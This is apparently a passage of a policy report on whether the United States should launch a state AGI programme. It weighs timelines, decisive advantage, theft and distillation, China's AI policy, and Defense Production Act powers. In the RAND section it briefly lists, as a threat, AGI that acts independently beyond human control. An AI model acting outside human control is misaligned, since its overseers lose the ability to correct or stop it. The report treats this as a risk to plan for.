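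Track records favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with proven records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they promised within six months took between six and 18. But a forecaster can underestimate next year's test scores and still be right that the last missing abilities will take decades. Hassabis, one of the optimists, lists learning from experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved. He has also admitted using some of his urgent language to get governments' attention.

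A government has good reason to treat AGI by 2030 as a serious possibility, but no good reason to plan around a particular year. Advocates of a crash programme tend to understate how much this uncertainty matters. A programme that Congress first funds in 2027 will have built very little if AGI arrives that year, and a crash programme is unnecessary if AGI arrives in 2050. A construction programme helps most if AGI arrives in the early 2030s, because there would be time to build but not to delay.

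### Whether AGI would be decisive

Aschenbrenner argued for a decisive advantage in another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. Almost all his claims there concern superintelligence, which is roughly the higher of the Commission's two standards. He expected it soon after AGI because he thought AGI systems would take over AI research. A system that met only the lower standard would be enormously valuable, but it would not by itself provide the advantage he described.

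Cyber operations have the most evidence behind them. Aschenbrenner thought superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's armed forces. In *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos Preview model can, without human help, find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. With access to the model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. This is a company's account of its own product, but even if it is accurate, the same capability can reduce an attacker's advantage, because a defender who gets the tool early can fix the flaws an attacker would have used. Finding flaws in a browser is also much easier than disabling a country's forces so completely that they cannot respond.

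The claim about weapons research depends on how much superintelligence would speed up military progress. Aschenbrenner expected it to compress a century of progress into less than a decade, so a two-year lead would be worth at least twenty years at the normal pace. He compared this with the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimated that the American-led coalition had a 20- to 30-year technological lead over Iraq. The coalition finished the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000.

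The argument depends on military research becoming ten times faster. METR found a speedup of about two times, in software research at a company with vast computing power. New weapons also need materials, test ranges, factories and trained crews, and the coalition had built its weapons and practised with them before the war began. If military research doubled in speed, a two-year lead would be worth four years, a gap that is common between rival powers. His economic claim, growth of tens of percent a year, similarly depends on robots good enough to build factories full of more robots.

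Unlike Iraq, China and Russia have nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner saw this difficulty and suggested that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could secretly sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. None of this is impossible, but an attacker would have to believe that it would all work at the same moment, the first time, against an opponent with strong reasons to hide a few weapons. A handful of surviving warheads would deter most presidents. The claim that nuclear deterrents could be overcome is the most speculative step in the argument, and without it the advantage from AGI is not decisive against China and Russia.

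RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, takes a broader view. Jim Mitre, who leads its work on emerging risks, testified to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he wrote with his colleague Joel Predd. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, said AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to retaliate in kind. It might shift the balance of power as armed forces adopt it and change how they hide, strike and command. It might also help non-experts make dangerous weapons, or act independently, beyond human control. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might make countries so fearful of one another that they build up arms or strike first.

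Racing to develop AGI makes most sense if the main problem is the wonder weapon. If AGI changes power through adoption, developing it first matters less. Mitre pointed to the history of military innovation, which suggests that using a new technology at scale matters more than inventing it. A country that developed AGI second could still lead in using it. That would favour a programme like the one NSCAI proposed in 2021, which included training, testing and faster purchasing. Winning the race would also not stop a terrorist from using a copied model or make an uncontrollable system controllable. Mitre has stressed that easing one of these problems can make another worse, according to NSI's summary of his remarks (2025), which has the same title as his testimony.

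Mitre asked the national-security community to plan for AGI, and offered his list of five as a way to check whether the next National Defense Strategy had done so. He did not rank the five by likelihood or ask for a crash programme.

### Whether a lead would last

If one country built AGI first, others could try to steal the trained model, which is a file, or the methods that produced it. Anyone with the file and enough chips could run the AGI. Aschenbrenner thought someone could explain the essential methods in a one-hour call. He concluded that unless American companies improved their security very soon, China could steal what it needed. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories.

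People cite the ease of theft from the laboratories as a reason for a state project. It is a good reason to protect the laboratories, but it also weakens the case for the project. If theft is that easy, being first is worth very little until security improves, and more money for development would in effect pay for China's model as well.

A rival can also catch up without spies. One way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese companies have done this to American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It says they have also smuggled in restricted chips and rented others in South-East Asia. Any company that sells access to its best model exposes it to some distillation. A country could prevent that by keeping its AGI secret, but it would give up the commercial revenue that pays for the next model.

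Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the Chinese model Yi-Large had reached the level of GPT-4 more than a year after OpenAI released it. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead over the best Chinese models at "at least several months", and called such estimates uncertain. Both figures are rough and come from people who want the United States to do more, and the second is a minimum, but neither suggests that the lead grew in those two years. China's open-weight models must trail by at least as much as its best ones, since Anthropic reports that Chinese companies now tend to keep their strongest models private. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, anyone can have that level of capability permanently, so these releases limit how long a leader can keep any particular ability to itself.

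Anthropic also cited an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will produce only 4% as much computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026. If a gap that wide has produced a lead of only months, leads in this field are hard to hold. Anthropic blames the smuggling and the distillation. It may be right, but that would still mean that rivals can keep up by imitation.

The one good argument for a lasting lead, however, is automated research. If two developers are a year apart and both double their capability every year, the leader's system is twice as good. If automated research cuts the doubling time to three months for both, the same one-year lag makes the leader's system 16 times as good. This is why Aschenbrenner thought a lead of only months might be enough in a fast enough take-off.

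But the follower in this example is still only one year behind. The delay grows only if the leader speeds up more than the follower does. An advantage in chips could cause that, because more chips allow more experiments, which yield better methods, which get more out of each chip. A follower who steals last month's methods still lacks the chips. Anthropic expects this cycle to speed up as models do more of the research. METR's study of one American company gives this sensible hypothesis some support, since it suggests that AI has begun to accelerate AI research there. But a study of one company cannot show that the gap with China has widened. The effect is also not confined to that company. The Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that Google was entering the same cycle.

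If the delay does not grow, the leader has a year, or a few months, to do something that the follower cannot undo. Aschenbrenner accepted this. He wanted the United States to preserve its lead by setting up a nonproliferation regime and, if necessary, enforcing it, while offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it gave up its own superintelligence. The premise then depends on a political prediction that an American president would be willing and able to make a nuclear-armed rival surrender its AI programme within months, and measurements of AI progress cannot test that prediction.

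### What companies cannot do

"Securing" a lead can mean getting ahead or protecting the lead from theft, and the evidence for the two is very different. American companies got ahead without a state AGI programme. Anthropic credits commercial innovation, private capital and government controls on chip exports, and thinks tighter controls and action against distillation could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Anthropic has an interest in measures that hold back its competitors and leave it independent, but its proposal shows that someone can accept most of Aschenbrenner's fears about China and still want something much smaller than his project.

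Aschenbrenner is more convincing on protection. He thought security alone was enough to require a government project, because a company facing a determined intelligence service would need intrusive staff vetting, constant monitoring, rooms built for classified work and physical defence of its data centres. A private employer can do some of that, but it has no intelligence agency to warn it who is targeting it. But this only supports government help with security, or government orders to improve it. The licensing regime that Harris and colleagues proposed to the State Department could impose security conditions without the state acquiring anything.

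Aschenbrenner considered regulation and rejected it as too slow. He imagined a year in which the situation changes every week and officials must decide, on ambiguous data, whether to delay a training run while China races ahead with stolen weights. A rule-making agency would be useless in such a year. But his objection holds only if automated research takes off that quickly, which is the least certain part of the case for mobilising.

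### Whether a state programme would do better

Six premises are a lot to get right at once. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, all six would hold only about a quarter of the time. Someone who sees mobilisation as insurance can live with that, because a one-in-four chance of permanent subjection is well worth insuring against. The reasoning can be put as a rough inequality, in which the programme is worth having if

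$$p \times d \times L > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance that AGI comes soon and gives its first owner a decisive advantage, $L$ is the loss if that owner is a rival, $d$ is how much the programme lowers the chance that a rival owns it first, and $C$ is the programme's cost, including any new dangers it creates.

A huge loss $L$ can make up for a small probability $p$, so the claims about timing and decisive weapons need only be plausible. The claim about a lasting lead is harder to defend this way, because $L$ is enormous only if the loss is permanent. A rival's advantage that fades after a year or two could still do terrible harm, but states already guard against that sort of harm with ordinary defence budgets, alliances and nuclear deterrents.

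If $d$ is zero, the case for a state programme fails however large $L$ is. The programme should be compared with private companies backed by good government security and strict chip controls, since those measures lower the same risk at less cost. A state programme has to lower the risk further than they do. It is doubtful that public money would add anything to what the companies already spend, so the claim that it would needs its own evidence. If the programme spurred a rival to hurry, $d$ could be negative.

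A government would not necessarily succeed where companies would fail. Aschenbrenner acknowledged this, writing that he was "not confident that a government project would be competent" at handling the dangers, and that almost nobody had worked out how to organise one.

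## Is China running a state race to AGI?

Jacob Helberg's statement that China is racing towards AGI can mean any of four things:

- China wants to lead the world in AI.
- Chinese companies want to build AGI.
- The Chinese state directs and pays for a race to AGI.
- China could win that race.

Almost nobody disputes that China wants to lead in AI, and some Chinese companies openly say they want AGI. The argument for an American crash programme depends much more on the claims that the Chinese state is racing to AGI and that it could win than on either of these points.

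### The ambition to lead

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a development plan for AI. The plan set goals for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels" by 2030 and for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) notes that the target now appears in practically every congressional briefing on the subject.

The plan set a modest target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion renminbi by 2030. Lovely converted this to about $190 billion and compared it with forecasts by the data company Statista, which expected the Chinese AI market to reach $155 billion in 2030 and the American one $224 billion. At the exchange rate that the US-China Commission's staff used in 2026, the target is about $140 billion, so China could meet it and still fall short of Statista's forecast. Some forecasters think AGI could more than double output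 per person every year, and a government that expected anything like that would hardly have set so low a target. But the State Council wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so the plan is a poor guide to what Chinese leaders want now.

Xi Jinping's recent statements are more urgent. In April 2025 he told a Politburo study session that China needed a nationwide mobilisation for AI, according to MERICS (2025), a German institute that studies China. He wanted the country to be self-reliant, with chips, software and models that no foreign government could cut off. MERICS describes this emphasis on self-reliance as fairly new. Earlier official documents called for international cooperation, but American restrictions persuaded many people in China that the country needed an AI industry that could survive sanctions.

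Four months later the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets for using AI in science, industry, public services and government. China's leader has called for a mobilisation and his government has set national goals for AI, but those goals are secure supply and widespread use.

### What the companies say and spend

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI. DeepSeek is the start-up whose R1 model surprised American developers in January 2025, and Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Chan thought the Chinese industry as a whole cared more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines.

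Chinese companies have the same reasons as American ones to promise investors spectacular results, so their spending is better evidence than their speeches. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. According to the staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, the largest Chinese training run the staff listed for 2025.

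Low spending does not necessarily mean low ambition, though, because Chinese start-ups have trouble buying advanced chips and raising money. Even a company that badly wanted to build AGI might have to settle for cheap, efficient models.

Chinese companies' habit of publishing their models is stronger evidence, because a company that thought its next model would give China a decisive advantage would be foolish to let the Pentagon download it. This evidence is getting weaker, however, as Chinese companies have begun to hold back their strongest models. The chairmen of two House committees also wrote in November 2026 that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

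### What the state directs

When Lovely complained that the Commission's 2024 report contained no evidence for Helberg's claim, he was referring to the Chinese state. He accepted that the Communist Party has long wanted to lead in AI, but argued that this is different from deliberately trying to build AGI. He also pointed to signs of caution. The 2017 plan includes the goal of more comprehensive AI laws and ethical rules. In July 2024 the party released a document that Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, called the clearest sign yet that safety worries had reached the top leadership.

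Lovely compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show whether Helberg was wrong. Lovely said he was not ruling out that China was rushing to build AGI.

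William Hannas and colleagues at the think tank CSET are the best-known analysts who do find AGI in Chinese state research plans. In July 2022 they published *China's Advanced AI Research*, subtitled "Monitoring China's Paths to 'General' Artificial Intelligence". The Commission recommended a race to AGI more than two years later, so commissioners could have consulted the study for evidence of Chinese interest in general AI.

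How much such plans prove depends on how 通用人工智能 is translated. The term puts "general" before "artificial", and translators usually render it as "artificial general intelligence". *Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the analyst Ngor Luong for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that in Chinese documents the term means broadly capable AI and does not imply equality with human intelligence. A team at Shanghai AI Lab, for example, says its software for controlling robots advances them towards "scalable, general-purpose intelligence", by which the team means robots that can follow instructions in many settings. *Two Loops* cites the study by Hannas and colleagues for its reading of the term, so both sides of the argument can draw on that study.

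A city that subsidises "general AI" may therefore be paying for factory software, so counting the phrase in official documents will overstate the number of AGI programmes. The ambiguity is only partly reassuring, though, because Luong allowed that such systems might equal people in some or all domains. A system general enough to run any factory, laboratory or government office would meet Harris and colleagues' definition of AGI, or come close to it, whatever its sponsors called it. Hannas and colleagues' claim that China pays for research that leads towards AGI is compatible with Lovely's that nobody has shown a race, because a race also requires urgency and enough money to make that urgency credible.

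Chan told the House committee that the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI. He highlighted two items in the current five-year plan, embodied AI (AI that controls robots and other machines) and a call for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, especially on chips. He did not list AGI among the plan's priorities. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) similarly describes Beijing's discussion of AI as more concerned with industry and less abstract than Washington's talk of a race to AGI. Chan was one of its five authors, so the two sources are not fully independent.

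Chinese news outlets take the same line. Al Jazeera's *من الرقائق إلى الوكلاء الأذكياء.. الصين تبني نظاما موازيا للذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that China Daily stresses cheap models that many people can use, and that the state news agency Xinhua treats manufacturing as the real test of AI. The Chinese state decides much of what these outlets print, so they are good evidence of how it wants people to see its policy but weaker evidence of what the policy is.

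### What the state pays for

The Chinese state spends a great deal on AI. RAND lists an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups and a national network that pools computing power from public and private data centres. Chan also cites a $138 billion state venture capital fund whose main targets include embodied AI. Luong reports that the provincial governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by as much as half, though data centres in those regions were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. RAND also found that officials allocate AI chips to companies inefficiently.

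A much larger figure, which needs confirmation, comes from *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small news site. It reports that the industry ministry has a target for national computing capacity backed by $532 billion of planned investment over five years, or about $106 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's count.

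Beijing subsidises businesses' use of existing models and funds robots, data collection and open-source software. This spending is better suited to spreading AI through the economy than to reaching AGI quickly. China also has several fiercely competitive developers, whereas Aschenbrenner expected an American state project to merge the leading companies.

Chan called one Chinese effort "Manhattan Project-like", but it aims to build a nearly self-sufficient semiconductor industry, not AGI. Huawei coordinates chip factories and equipment makers, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the tool that prints the finest circuits. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell these machines to China, and the Chinese prototype is probably years away from commercial use. American Affairs names the vice premier Ding Xuexiang and a team at the state planning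 agency among the leaders. Chan attributed the effort's urgency to American export controls.

China's chip programme does not show what the country's leaders intend to do with AI. It could be preparation for an AGI programme, which would need those chips, but China would want them anyway for data centres, robots and weapons.

China could still have an AGI project as secret as the original Manhattan Project. But with current methods, a serious attempt would use an enormous number of advanced chips, which China lacks. Officials would probably have to take them from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing.

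### Whether China could win

If computing power decides the race, the United States is well ahead. Luong cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, while China's main cloud companies made less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, so the numbers are uncertain, but even by that estimate the four American companies spent over three times as much.

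Chinese chip-makers held 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and its rival Cambricon plans to deliver 500,000. Each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links many of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Chan expected these efforts to keep Chinese AI advancing but not to close the gap in individual chips, and he judged China's best models to be several months or more behind. RAND forecast "at least a close second place" for China.

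The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party were more alarmed in their joint report of November 2026. Their chairmen wrote in the foreword that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in critical areas, especially cybersecurity. Their example was a model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete cyberattack tools without human help about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology said only that Zhipu's model was the most capable open-weight model for cyber work so far. Matching an older American model in one field is also far from reaching AGI first.

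The committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models by distillation. If so, there is reason to doubt that China will overtake the United States, because nobody can distil a model that doesn't exist yet. Chan agreed that distillation was serious but thought it could improve a model only so far. He credited Chinese laboratories with real inventions, such as DeepSeek's method for cutting the memory and computation a model needs to process long texts. China also has the researchers, who by one count made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022.

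China's best chance of winning is if AGI depends more on a clever idea than on a vast data centre. That is possible, but neither government can do much to find out in advance.

The national-security case for mobilising requires only that a rival might reach AGI first, and a Chinese company could do that without a state race. If DeepSeek did, the Chinese government could probably take control of the system, even if it had never planned to build one. Lovely's objection therefore doesn't defeat the case, but it does weaken the claim that there is an emergency, because the US government would be facing underfunded companies a few months behind instead of a state crash programme of unknown size.

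### What US official bodies found in 2026

In the March paper, Luong described a Chinese strategy built on two feedback loops. In the first, digital loop, Chinese companies publish their models, other developers adapt them, and the improvements attract more users. By the end of 2025, developers had published over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the second, factories that use AI produce data that isn't available on the internet, and developers use it to make better models for other factories.

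Small, specialised models connect the loops. A model that checks products on an assembly line doesn't need the most advanced chips, so export controls barely affect it. Luong concluded from this that American policy might be aimed at the wrong part of the competition.

Download figures support the digital loop, but the factory loop is closer to a forecast. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved a little over $140,000 a year. The saving is useful but small, and the example doesn't show that the factory's data improved anyone else's model. Luong also described obstacles, including strict data laws, online services that don't share their data, and censors who keep deleting web pages. The paper leaves open whether China preferred this strategy or adopted it because it lacked chips. Michael Kuiken, by then the Commission's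 vice chair, was less tentative and told Reuters that China's lead in deploying embodied AI grows over time, according to Habertürk's *Çin açık kaynak yapay zekada ABD’yi geride bırakıyor!*.

Luong wrote that, in China's view, leadership in AI comes through widespread adoption and repeated improvement, "not through a single breakthrough model". Sixteen months earlier, the Commission had recommended a race to such a breakthrough.

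The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission returned to AI in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on 18 November. The AI chapter, "Silicon to Sovereignty", concerns China's attempt to control the whole AI "stack", which means everything from silicon to finished models. The Commission judged that Chinese companies still lag in making advanced processors, memory and chip-making equipment, and that export controls are the main reason for a large remaining gap in computing power, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, which relays a CNBC report. It also found that Chinese companies had used Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. But American Affairs argues that the American attempt to hold China back at these choke points has failed. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because China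 can be building a chip industry faster than Washington hoped and still have far too few chips.

The Commission's military findings concern AI that armed forces can use now. The Syrian state news agency SANA reports in *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية.. جبهة جديدة في سباق التفوق العسكري* that the Chinese army is seeking Nvidia's advanced chips for drone swarms, target recognition and software that helps commanders make decisions. Such systems could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan without being close to AGI. On civilian AI, Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the commissioners worried about the data and cybersecurity risks of Chinese open-weight models in the United States.

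The House joint report, published two days later, covers only those models. The committees began their inquiry in April 2026, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release announcing the results. They questioned the rental platform Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. They found that American companies use Chinese models widely because the models are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best.

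*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much as Chinese ones for the same amount of text. It also notes that in August 2026, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could greatly understate the use of Chinese models, because companies can also run them privately. The data could also overstate their use, because developers who use a service for comparing models probably care more about price than most customers do.

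The committees attributed commercial and strategic motives to China. They described open-weight distribution as a deliberate policy to make other countries dependent, and said state funds and subsidised computing power helped developers survive heavy losses. The chairmen compared this policy to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. Uren found the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy", because hidden flaws are a problem with any AI system. He thought the bigger danger was that American companies would lose to products that were good enough and far cheaper.

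All this describes a contest over adoption, cost and supply chains, along with military uses of existing AI. The chairmen applied the language of a race to their own country, writing that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used stolen intelligence to close the gap. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, so the chairmen may have meant only better AI.

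The House committees were also investigating why American companies buy Chinese models, and an inquiry into purchasing would not necessarily find a state laboratory working on AGI. They put some of their findings in a classified annex.

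## What legal and financial powers would a mobilisation use?

A US government that decided to mobilise for AGI would start with laws it already has. The most important is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders and pay companies to expand production. The DX rating that the US-China Commission wanted for AI comes from this Act. The government also has powers over contracting, federal land and security clearances. With enough money from Congress, it could use all these powers to buy a great deal very quickly, but they would give it much less control over companies than the term "Manhattan Project" suggests.

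### How a priority rating works

The Commerce Department administers the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which sets the sequence in which companies fill defence orders. *Subpart 11.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, sets out two priority ratings, DX and DO. DX orders come before DO orders, and both come before unrated orders. Orders with the same rating rank equally.

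The Defense Department gives most of its contracts a DO rating. DX ratings are rare, and only the secretary of defense or the deputy secretary can approve one. Robert Gates approved one in 2007 for armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq. The secretary could already give an AI programme a DX rating without the direction from Congress that the Commission recommended.

A rated order must state its rating, give a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" doesn't count) and certify that it is for national defence. The company that receives the order must then put the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. If the Pentagon placed a DX order for a computing cluster, the server maker would pass the rating to its suppliers of processors, cables and cooling equipment, and they would pass it to theirs. A small company three steps down the supply chain could therefore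 have to fill a DX order without having dealt with the government.

Suppose a supplier can ship 100 units this quarter and holds orders for 130, all due by the end of the quarter.

| Type of order | Units ordered | Units shipped | Units delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DX | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| DO | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Unrated | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The rated orders take 70 units, so the unrated buyers get 30 of the 60 units they ordered and wait for the rest. If the DX orders doubled to 60, the unrated buyers would get nothing. If the supplier could ship 130 units, it would fill every order and the ratings would make no difference, because a supplier has to rearrange its schedule only when it can't otherwise meet the rated delivery dates.

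Suppliers can't refuse a rated order just because another customer pays more or has waited longer. In the Code of Federal Regulations, *Part 700—Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016) sets out the detailed rules on accepting, rejecting and scheduling orders, and the limits on what officials may rate. A supplier that can't meet the delivery date must reject the order and offer the earliest date it can. It may also refuse if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale, or if it doesn't supply the item. It normally has ten working days to answer a DX order and 15 to answer a DO order. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A large AI company could easily pay the fine, but prison would be a serious penalty for its executives. The Act also protects a company from paying damages to customers whose orders it delays to fill rated ones.

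### Would the government be first in line for every AI chip?

Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that a DX rating would give the government priority access to every graphics processor Nvidia sells and every one already installed in the big cloud companies' American data centres. He wrote that it would also cover AI companies' models, data-labelling services and industrial transformers, and concluded that this came close to "command-and-control powers" over whatever the AGI programme needed.

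He is partly right about new chips. A DX rating on a government order for Nvidia processors would get the government those chips before any commercial buyer, but it would still have to place the order and pay for it. In the example, the government orders 30 of the 100 units under a DX rating, which leaves 70 for everyone else. It could take the whole output only by ordering all 100. Taking most of the chips that the four largest American technology companies buy would require a budget on the scale of the $650 billion they plan to spend in 2026.

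The rating also loses its legal force outside the United States. Nvidia designs its processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. A DX order could change which of Nvidia's customers received the chips that arrive from Taiwan, but it couldn't compel TSMC to make more chips for Nvidia or to make Nvidia's first. The United States and some of its allies have agreed to help one another with priority orders, but these agreements rely on goodwill.

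Existing data centres are a harder case because a cloud company doesn't sell its installed processors, so it could refuse a rated order for the hardware. But it does rent out computing time, and rated orders can buy services as well as goods, so it would have to accept an order for computing time and delay unrated customers if necessary. Ball's claim is therefore roughly right for companies that rent out their computers, but weaker for an AI company that built a data centre only for its own training runs. A supplier may refuse an order for something it produces only for its own use if it has sold none in the past two years. If it has sold some, it may refuse rated orders beyond the quantity, or the share of its output, that it sold in that time. The same rule might protect a model that a company uses internally and has never released.

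A data centre also needs electricity and water, which Commerce's system does not cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the Commerce Department agency that runs the system, explained in a training presentation that each department can prioritise only its own kind of resource. The Energy Department has separate rules for energy, and the Defense Department is responsible for water. Someone with a DX rating for processors who needed power to run them would have to ask the Energy Department for help.

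### A programme or an "ecosystem"

The Commission wanted the DX rating to cover a whole "ecosystem", but officials place rated orders in support of an "approved program", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *11.601 Definitions* (2014) describes as one that the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security has found necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. Unlike a programme, an ecosystem has no manager who knows how many transformers it needs or by what date, and an order isn't valid without a quantity and a date.

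This is partly a drafting problem, which a determined administration could solve. The secretary could approve a national AGI programme and rate every order it placed. The ratings would then spread to thousands of suppliers and reach much of the ecosystem. But a start-up's order of chips for its own product would still be unrated, because it wouldn't be part of the programme.

If officials managed to rate the whole industry, the rating would lose much of its value. If all 130 orders in the example were rated DX, the supplier still couldn't ship more than 100 units, and it would have to fill the orders by delivery date, regardless of which mattered most. AI orders would also compete on equal terms with the few weapons programmes that already have DX ratings.

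The government also has the power to allocate resources, which suits an ecosystem better. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) set out how Commerce may allocate materials, services and facilities, in emergencies and at other times. Officials could tell a company to reserve part of its capacity for future rated orders, or limit how much of a material anyone may use for a given purpose. Such orders would come much closer to the command economy Ball feared. However, before the president uses the Act to control the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, he must find that the product is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting that market. Presidents have rarely used the allocation power since the Korean War,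 though an order in April 2020 used it to keep medical masks and gloves in the country during the pandemic.

These limits are all less firm than they look, because they depend largely on what counts as national defence. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that administrations of both parties have used an "ever-expanding definition" of the term to subsidise industries they favour. Grabow writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes most such intervention, but recent spending under the Act supports his argument.

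### Paying for capacity

A priority rating moves a buyer's order ahead of others but doesn't increase the total supply. Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government expand supply by making or guaranteeing loans, buying products in advance, promising future purchases, and installing its own equipment in private factories. The president must first find that the product is essential to national defence and that industry won't provide enough of it in time without help.

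A purchase commitment removes risk for suppliers. A company that makes transformers may hesitate to build a factory if it fears the data-centre boom will end before the factory opens. If the government promises to buy a fixed amount at a fixed price, the company can borrow against that promise. In July 2025 the Pentagon made a similar promise to the rare-earths producer MP Materials, guaranteeing a minimum price for ten years, and also bought shares in the company. An AGI programme would probably find such commitments more useful for electrical equipment than for AI processors, whose makers already have more orders than they can fill.

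President Trump has already made the determination that a mobilisation would need for its power supply. It names "transformers, transmission lines and conductors" as essential to the national defence, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The Energy Department used it to justify up to $50 million for new transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. Another determination, on natural gas, supported $42 million for a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

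In July 2025 Congress set aside $1 billion for purchases under the Act, available until 30 September 2027. The four largest American technology companies together would spend that much in just over half a day at the rate they planned for 2026. By October 2026 the Energy Department had announced plans for up to $592 million of it, including $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants and $75 million for a coal export terminal. It had also promised to help expand a Texas oil refinery, without naming a sum. Roll Call reported that Congress wrote no further directions into the law, although Republican leaders had fossil-fuel projects in mind. An administration could therefore have chosen to spend the money on chip factories instead, but the remaining $400 million or so would pay for only a very small part of one.

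### Multiyear contracts

Most AGI spending would have to come through ordinary contracts. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and officials may not promise money that Congress hasn't provided. A company that builds a data centre for the government wants to know it will still be paid in year four. A multiyear contract gives it that assurance by committing the government to several years of purchases, usually up to five, and to a cancellation charge if Congress later stops the money.

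The Pentagon can already sign multiyear contracts, but the law that allows them is designed for purchases such as submarines or missiles. Officials must expect the need to stay much the same, the design to be stable and the technical risks not to be excessive. A programme to invent AGI could hardly meet those conditions, since nobody knows what the design will be. The largest contracts also need specific approval from Congress. The "broad multiyear contracting authority" that the Commission requested would address these limits, though the Commission did not explain this. To grant it, Congress would have to relax the usual tests and would lose some of its power to stop a failing programme.

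Officials can get some of this flexibility from "other transactions", agreements exempt from most normal purchasing rules, which the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. They make it easier to deal with companies that have never worked for the government, but they don't provide funding.

In late 2026 even the existing authority was largely out of use. Congress was funding the government through a stopgap law (Congressional Record, 2026), which bars the Defense Department and most other agencies from using its money to start new projects. The Defense Department also can't use the money to raise production above the previous year's rate. *Division A*, a Senate Appropriations Committee staff summary, adds that the department can't use it to enter multiyear contracts unless the law makes an exception. These provisions are standard and would probably reappear in another stopgap. An agency could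 still use money from other laws, such as the $1 billion for the Act, but it couldn't have used the stopgap to begin a Manhattan Project for AGI.

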